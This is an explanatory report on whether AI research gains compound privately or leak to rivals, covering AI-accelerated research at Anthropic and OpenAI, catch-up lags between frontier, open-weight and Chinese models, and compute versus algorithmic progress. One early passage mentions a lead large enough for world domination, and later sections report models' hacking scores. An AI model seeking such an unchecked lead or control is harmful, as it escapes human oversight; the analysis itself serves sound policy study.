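# Do AI research gains made inside one company leak to its competitors?

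## What does it mean for AI research gains to compound in private?

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. Suppose that in January a company's unreleased model helps its researchers find a training method that gives the same performance for half the compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models). The company tells nobody. By July a rival may have the method too, because it hired someone who knew it or because its own researchers discovered it themselves. Or the rival may still be training the old way, while the first company has used the method to build a better model and, with that model's help, has found two more methods.

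A research gain is anything a developer learns or builds that lets it make better models, or make them sooner or at lower cost. The leader is the developer that is ahead, and a follower is one that is behind and may learn from it. Private compounding is the loop in the example, in which a developer's own models speed up its research, which yields better models, which speed it up further. If the gains reach followers within months, the whole field advances with the leader. If they stay inside the company, its lead can keep growing. Some writers worry about the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

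### How the loop runs

The compounding starts when a developer deploys a new model inside the company, often before customers see it. Researchers hand part of their work to the model and run more experiments each month. Many of those experiments fail, but the successful ones yield, among other things, what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has called compute multipliers, which are changes that make a given amount of compute go further. The next training run uses them, so the new model is better than extra chips alone would have made it. That model then replaces the old one inside the company and does more of the research, and the company doesn't have to publish anything at any step.

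Research gains compound only if each new model speeds up research more than the last one did. If one model doubles the company's original pace and its successor does the same, research stays at twice that pace. Diminishing returns make acceleration harder to sustain, since researchers make the easy discoveries first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the speedup from better models with the slowdown from diminishing returns. It estimates that the efficiency of training and running language models doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has been growing. On that basis, progress would keep accelerating once AI could do all of AI research, even with no new hardware. This conclusion rests on a simple model and assumes full automation, which no developer has reached. Forethought also identified two constraints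 that could slow progress: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model can take months.

The latest published figures suggest that Anthropic's research has sped up roughly twofold overall. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, found the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks up to late October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff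 report much larger gains in their own work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, published in the company's *When AI builds itself*, the median answer was about four times the output they would have had without AI, which the company thought somewhat high. More recent informal reports run to about twelve times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). OpenAI measures effort instead, and by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI cautions that overall progress will probably lag behind such metrics.

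Researchers can work twelve times as fast while models improve only twice as fast. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and all the compute multipliers found so far, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, multipliers have to arrive three times as fast for total growth to double. If multipliers used to supply two thirds, they have to arrive two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not change, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as a company uses them up faster, which raises the estimate to about ten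 times, though Cotra calls this figure very uncertain.

The weak point is the assumption about experiment compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for testing their ideas. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiments use a separate compute budget. When Tadepalli allows for growth in that budget, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This matters a good deal for leaks because employees who leave can take ideas to a rival but not the compute used to test them.

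Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the public record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers." So Anthropic, at least, thinks rivals could use even some of the evidence about how its research is going.

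### Five kinds of gain

Ideas are the easiest gains to copy. Multi-query attention, a 2019 change that cuts the memory a language model needs to relate the words of a text to one another, takes only a few lines to describe. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that it was later used in Falcon, PaLM and StarCoder, models from three different developers. Josephson also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the usual compute multiplier at about 1.2, with medium ones near 2 and rare ones near 10.

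Finding such an idea, however, can be expensive. Josephson's team surveyed the history of language models and concluded that the largest gains had appeared only at large scale, so somebody had to pay for large experiments before anyone knew the methods worked. The exact split between gains that depend on scale and gains that don't is uncertain, because the team's own tests used a small model of 165 million parameters and much of the classification rests on reading the literature. Whatever the split, the developer that finds a method has also paid for the attempts that failed, and a follower that hears which one worked can skip them. An algorithmic secret, which is an unpublished method or finding that makes training more effective, can therefore be very valuable.

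Engineering know-how is harder to transfer. Part of it is in code, which can be copied like any other file. The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as knowing which odd reading during a training run means trouble or which setting to try next. People learn it mainly by working together, so a company that is behind has to pay salaries and spend months to acquire it.

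Data and training environments are closer to ideas. A training environment is a set of practice tasks with a scoring method, which a model learns from by trial and error. Building a good collection takes skilled people and a lot of compute, but a competitor can copy one onto a disk if it gets permission or steals the files.

The same goes for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which would take an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. By Josephson's figures, the final training run took 2.79 million hours of chip time. Whoever has the weights can run the model, though the weights do not include the method for training the next one. The weights are more valuable in a compounding loop, because the model itself does research.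 A follower with the weights of a leader's internal model, and enough chips to run many copies, could start a similar loop.

A developer with better models can earn more from them and spend the money on chips. Competitors cannot copy this compute or use chips that are busy with the leader's experiments, so a follower that wants the same advantage has to find its own money and supplier. Relying on revenue also limits how private the loop can be, because a company that sold nothing would have to buy its chips with investors' money.

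Although ideas, data and weights all cost almost nothing to copy, some are harder for competitors to get than others. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but it has no comparable way to guard an idea that two hundred of its employees need for their work.

### Three ways for a follower to catch up

A leak here is any route by which a leader's research gain reaches a follower, whether or not it is lawful or intended. In the opening example, the rival might get the training method from a former employee of the leader, from something the leader publishes, or from a stolen file.

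The rival might also find the method independently. Leading developers work on similar problems with similar tools, so one may be able to repeat another's discovery within months. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a leak, because they see only that the rival's models improved. Hoarding, which means keeping a discovery in-house so that rivals must find it themselves, can stop leaks but not independent discovery. If a company makes a discovery in January that a rival would find on its own in July, secrecy gives the company a lead of six months at most, however good its security. If Josephson is right about scale, the rivals most likely to find the big gains unaided are those that can afford large experiments.

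A rival can also benefit from the leader's product without learning the method behind it. It can pay for the leader's released model and use it to write code, which speeds up its own research, but it can't rent an internal model that the leader hasn't released. The rival can go further through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Part of the leader's gain then leaks into the rival's model through access to the product.

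Real cases mix these routes. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on less powerful chips. Josephson credits several algorithmic improvements. One was a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for any given word. Researchers elsewhere had published that idea years before. Another was a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek had developed itself. A chart of test scores would show one company catching up, but not which gains came from others' work and which came from its own.

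### Time lead and capability lead

The leader's time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, and its capability lead is how much better its models are at a given moment. The capability lead can grow while the time lead stays the same. In a hypothetical example, the leader starts at 100 points on a test, gains 10 in the first year and, because its research has sped up, gains 20 in the second. The follower reaches each score exactly six months after the leader.

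| | Leader | Follower | Capability lead | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year one | 110 | 105 | 5 points | 6 months |
| End of year two | 130 | 120 | 10 points | 6 months |

The follower's delay is unchanged, but the gap in what the models can do has doubled. If the follower had instead stayed within 5 points at the faster pace, its delay would have shrunk to three months. One person could therefore report a steady lead and another a growing lead when looking at the same two companies. Lags are usually measured in months, so they are time leads, and the capability gap that each month represents depends on how fast the leader is moving.

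Both numbers also depend on the choice of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. Including recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A competitor that has matched the leader's best public model may therefore still be well behind the model the leader's own researchers use. Measures from inside the companies would help. One is a model's error in predicting text after its first stage of training, but labs rarely share this data, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

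The followers fall into three overlapping groups. The closest are the other leading US companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each trail one of the others on something, and they hire from the same small pool of people. The second group is Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. US export controls limit their access to the best chips, so they may get a leaked idea more easily than the chips needed to use it. The third group makes open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. It includes DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, and Meta, which did so with Llama. Once a gain goes into an open-weight model, every developer with the chips to run the model can use that gain in finished form.

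## How quickly do rivals catch up with the leading models?

On most measures, the best open-weight models of 2026 were three to six months behind the best model that any company had released. The leading US companies were closer to one another. In 2025 and 2026, the first rival to match a new best model usually took three weeks to three and a half months. These figures depend a lot on what counts as catching up, and they leave out unreleased models.

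### Computing a lag

Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. Few models have been run on every benchmark, and some benchmarks are much harder than others, so the index uses a method from exam design instead of a plain average, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an independent analysis. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that best fit the known results. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

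Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models for each day from January to May 2026. It took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To test significance, Epoch AI randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. An open model counted as having caught up with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models, because one that scores lower in 94% of the resamples still counts as having caught up.

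On 1 May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 151.6 points. The frontier first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 153.5. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was nearly five and a half months behind. But each score has an error of several points. If the redraws could not separate Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model from December with 154.2 points, the date when the frontier passed Kimi K2.6 would move to early February, when better models came out, and the lag would be less than three months.

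Over the whole period, the average lag was four months under the 5% rule and six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. The capability lead averaged 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so six months is probably the better estimate of the lag.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the leading models by an average of about three months since 2023 (3.5 months in the detailed analysis, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The later figure of four months is well inside that interval, and the two studies averaged in different ways, so the rise is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The lag has also varied widely. In mid-2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model,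 and the gap did not reopen until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The average lag was twice that of open-weight models in general, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that this study treated two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. Another is that Llama kept open-weight models near the frontier in 2024, while Chinese developers were further back. At the time of the study, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, a little over nine months after o3 came out.

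Moonshot announced its next big model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates Kimi K3's score at 155.5 from early test results, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That falls between the scores of two OpenAI models from February and March, which puts the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

In the newest figures, from 3 December 2026, Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo is 177 days behind (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same lags in an account of the Progress Index, which launched in late October, and names Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the model that Ergo matched. The Progress Index is a different measure from the Epoch index, so the 93 days don't show that the lag has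 fallen from four months to three.

### Leads among the US companies

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at 98 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

Those leads are for single models, though, and a company can overtake its own model. When o1 took first place in December 2024, it replaced o1-mini, also from OpenAI, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. By the same scores, OpenAI led again for 216 days in 2025, from when o3 took first place in April until Gemini 3 Pro did in November. So companies have held first place for much longer than seven weeks, though sometimes narrowly. For part of OpenAI's 2025 lead, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was within a point of o3, a difference well inside the margin of error.

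The time a different company took to reach each model's level is more useful for judging whether gains leak. Epoch AI's published dates and scores give the following lags.

| Leading model | Released | First rival to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 days |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
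| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 days |

Claude Fable 5 was actually 0.3 points short of GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far too small to mean anything.

The table shows only the fastest rival in each case, and other US companies were slower. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, reached a level that the leading models had passed about four months earlier, so Meta was about as far behind as the best open-weight developers. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta came out the same month with a score that the leading models had passed at least eight months before. Three days later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored higher than Grok 4.3 Beta and so put Moonshot ahead of one of the large US developers.

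Positions kept changing in the second half of the year. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. It tied with Claude Fable 5.1, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The gain from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 was as large as the average gap between open and closed models earlier in the year.

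### Looking backward and looking forward

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, matched it on several benchmarks 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) uses this case to distinguish two ways of measuring the gap. The backward-looking gap is the age of the frontier that an open model has just matched, which was 4.3 months in January 2025. The forward-looking gap is the time open models will need to match the current frontier. In September 2024 that was also 4.3 months, but nobody could know it until R1 came out.

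Studies usually report the backward-looking gap because it needs no forecast. The forward-looking gap matters more for judging whether a leader is pulling away, and the two can differ widely at any one moment. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the backward-looking measure. The forward-looking gap depends on when a Chinese developer would match Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model that launched on 7 April and probably scored about 161. Kimi K3 was 5.5 points short of that, and Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year. On that trend, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after its launch. The trend for Chinese developers as a group implied a gap of 11 months.

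The two gaps would be equal if both sides improved at the same steady rate. They differ because Anthropic had been gaining about 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included, or 18 without it. Both rates come from a handful of models, so the forecasts could easily be wrong by several months.

### Do benchmarks flatter the followers?

How far Kimi K3 lags behind the leading models depends on who chose the tests. Its developer, Moonshot, published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat the seven-week-old Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Those benchmarks included little serious mathematics and no tests of hacking or handling long documents. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which heavily weights agent tasks and short coding problems, and about five months behind on the Epoch index. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems,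 it still scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

Developers can see public benchmarks and train for them, so Ihle and colleagues compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. For each benchmark, they set several score thresholds and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap is larger on real work, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks that are easy to turn into benchmarks.

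Some of that difference may come from the private tests themselves. Testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which may have raised the scores of its models. Both problems would make the gap look larger than it is. Eight to 10 months is therefore not a reliable estimate of the lag, though public tests alone probably understate it.

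The choice of tests also affects whether the gap seems to be shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used a separate set of benchmarks for each of three eras and concluded that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. By their count, DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, with an updated R1 in May 2025. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, passed GPT-5.2 in six months. But Ihle and colleagues found that DeepSeek matched o1-preview after only 4.3 months, and from that starting point, the catch-up time has not halved. Ihle and colleagues' data show the gap at its smallest in January 2025 and growing since. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own combined score, but their firm still prefers Fable for its daily work.

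The widest gap in the published tests is in hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that the best models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the top US models reached step 28.5.

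A gap of 44 points may represent a lag of months rather than years. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever recorded. Such a jump opens a wide gap in scores at once, but the time lag grows only as months pass. The institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks. In 2025 the lag had been six to 10 months. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both of the joint tests, so it was probably no more than about eight months behind. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which trailed by six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

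Hacking scores may become less useful for measuring how quickly rivals catch up. Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so a low score for that model could reflect this decision as well as how far Moonshot is behind the leading models.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags are measured from one release to another, but a leader can use a model for its own research as soon as training ends. The lag between the ends of training is the release lag plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's delay. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5. If a follower releases its model 30 days after training ends, a leader's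 delay of 114 days would add 84 days to the lag, extending a four-month lag to almost seven months.

Counting unreleased models can change which company is ahead. Judging by public releases, OpenAI led Anthropic for most of the spring of 2026. But Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, nine days before GPT-5.4 Pro came out. If that version was already as good as the one launched in April, Anthropic was probably ahead while public scores showed OpenAI leading. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that both companies were holding back better models that summer, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

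### Copying, rediscovery and scale

Even an exact lag would not show whether followers copied the leader, rediscovered its methods or bought more chips. Cloutier and colleagues say followers catch up by reverse-engineering what the leader did. But according to their own history of o1-preview, every major lab was already publishing research by mid-2024 on giving models more computation when they answer. DeepSeek could have learned from o1-preview that the approach worked, or it could already have developed most of the method itself.

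Kimi K3 is just as hard to interpret. It has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, so Moonshot may have closed part of the gap through size. Moonshot may also have used distillation, which Anthropic says it has traced to Chinese labs several times. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than US ones since about autumn 2025, despite having less compute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists distillation, training aimed at well-known tests, luck, and the advantage of following a leader that has already shown which directions work as possible reasons.

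## How much of a lead is knowledge and how much is computing power?

Leaks can spread methods but not chips, so they can only erase the part of a lead that comes from better methods. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and methods that get four times as much out of each unit, which gives it 40 times as much effective compute. If every method leaks, the leader still has a tenfold advantage. If the leader had better methods but no extra chips, it would lose its whole lead once the follower had trained a new model with those methods.

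Researchers disagree about whether knowledge or computing power contributes more to a lead. A statistical study of models released up to March 2025 attributes most of the progress at the frontier to compute, whereas Anthropic's chief science officer credits better methods.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to explain why some language models score higher than others. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. After correcting the scores for lucky guesses, they estimated this equation:

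ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log10(compute) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score, so the left side is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a right answer. Compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The period term is progress shared by the whole field, with the two and a half years split into three periods. The developer term is whatever one company does consistently better than small developers, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The residual is the part of each model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

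Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 70% to about 84%. A gain of d from any other term is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(d/0.79). Shared progress added 0.69 between the first period and the last, so a developer in early 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. Oddly, all of that gain came by the end of the middle period, in June 2024.

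Mertens and colleagues then broke down the difference between the best models of the first and last periods, and the change over time in the smallest amount of compute that any major developer needed to score 15%.

| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| From | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) | Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) |
| To | GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
| Training compute, in operations | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
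| Change in log-odds due to compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Due to shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Due to the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Due to the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which alone accounts for more than the entire rise in the score. Compute's share of performance rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5, which the study summarizes as 80 to 90%. Methods mattered much more for small models, where the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and secret sauce contributed about equally to that fall.

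Some developers get far more out of their compute than others. Microsoft and Nvidia, which released mostly small models in this period, got about 60 times as much as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly nine to 13 times, but the standard errors for these three are nearly as large as the effects, so the study has not established that frontier companies have any lasting proprietary knowledge that makes them more efficient.

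Efficiency also varies widely within companies. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test the gap was 186-fold, while shared progress was worth an 11-fold increase in compute. If a company can't reproduce its own best results, a departing employee is unlikely to have a recipe to hand over.

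### What the regression leaves out

The 80 to 90% figure describes the improvement from the best model of 2023 to the best model of early 2025. It doesn't explain one company's lead over another on a given day, because both have been buying chips in the meantime. The developer term is closer to a measure of that lead, but it has a single value for each company over the whole two and a half years. If a company kept a method to itself for six months before a rival found it, the advantage would be counted in the residual. Rivals usually catch up within months, so these short-lived secrets matter most here. The residual is also the largest component, accounting for 47% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, compared with 32% for compute and about 14% for developers.

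The developer term also includes gains from training on other models' outputs. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down one of its larger models and training the smaller model to imitate the original. The study counts only the compute for the imitation training, so some of Minitron's apparent efficiency comes from compute that Nvidia used on the larger model. A follower that trained on a leader's outputs would look efficient for the same reason, and the regression would count the leak as the follower's own secret sauce.

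Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute such models use while answering. When they added the ten back, scale accounted for less of the frontier progress but was still the largest factor.

The compute figures are the weakest part of the study. For GPT-4.5 and other large closed models, it uses estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations. With that much compute, GPT-4.5 should have scored much higher than it did, so the table gives the individual model −1.3. OpenAI may have trained it very inefficiently, or the estimate may be too high. An estimate about 40 times lower would remove nearly all of the −1.3.

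Mertens and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and compute again came out as the main driver. But the study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is too high. It lists 10^25.8 operations, which is what the formula gives if all 671 billion weights count. The model uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3, so V3 can't have taken more than that.

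With the correction, compute grew about fivefold rather than 80-fold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. At the study's own rate, that growth accounts for 0.55 of the total gain of 1.8 in log-odds, or 30%. This figure is rough, because corrected data would also change the rate, but it means that the 80 to 90% depends heavily on one guess about GPT-4.5. The same miscount probably explains why DeepSeek, known for its efficiency, scores so low on the developer term.

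### Anthropic's evidence for better methods

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each. That is under a fortieth of the figure that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high.

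Some of the estimators agree. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, now thinks Anthropic trained them with about half as many chips as that guess assumed. But in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out greater use by the largest models, Mythos and Fable. An earlier public guess for Mythos Preview was 10^27 operations. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic has linked that model's jump in ability to a research advance it will not describe, and extra training compute was probably another cause. So outsiders can't tell how much of even one model's improvement came from research that could leak.

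Kaplan's statement is worth taking seriously because he can see data that nobody outside Anthropic can. But the company has not published the compute for each model, and it has a stake in the matter. California and New York both set the threshold for regulating frontier models at 10^26 operations. Anthropic has been asking since June for a limit of 10^25, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article.

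Kaplan's article also contains evidence that doesn't depend on the compute figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Yet Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The gain came from what Anthropic did after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error in training environments. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining result, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, the top model in the regression, had a better pretraining result than either but scored only 137. The regression's frontier therefore ends with a model that was already behind o1, which the study excluded.

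Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so these jumps don't come from knowledge alone. But they show that counting weights and training text misses much of what separated the best models after late 2024. The study also ends before the latest acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

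### How fast do methods improve?

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. Published estimates range from three to 60 times less. The low figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The 7.5-fold shared gain that Mertens and colleagues found equals a little over three times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses many benchmarks to place models on a common scale, found a higher rate, which Epoch AI gives as about six times a year.

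MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 to 60 times per year with a different measure, how quickly the least compute needed for a given score fell after some model first reached it. It uses models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, which made it easy for the next developer to look efficient. Without those two models, the commenter expected the estimate to fall to about the level of earlier ones.

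The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. The catch-up rate is still useful for studying leaks, because it reflects everything that makes an old level of ability easier for a follower to reach, including copied methods and training on a leader's outputs. A large gap between the two rates would suggest that followers get a lot of help, although inefficient leaders would produce the same gap.

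To convert efficiency gains into a share of total progress, researchers also need to know how fast training compute has grown. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at about 60% or 80% of the total, a little above the half to two thirds that Cotra used. Both figures are informed guesses, and they are far from the regression's result for the frontier.

### How both accounts could be right

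Some methods help more as training runs get bigger. The best-known example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If a company adopts such a method and then trains with ten times the compute, the gain depends on both the method and the compute, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

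Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods seem to cut the computing needed by a bit more than a factor of three. But if the company had used the new methods with 10^25 operations, the old ones might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a factor of 2.5. In another of Davidson's examples, a method cuts the computing needed by a factor of four at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 at 10^20, so a follower with few chips would gain very little from learning it.

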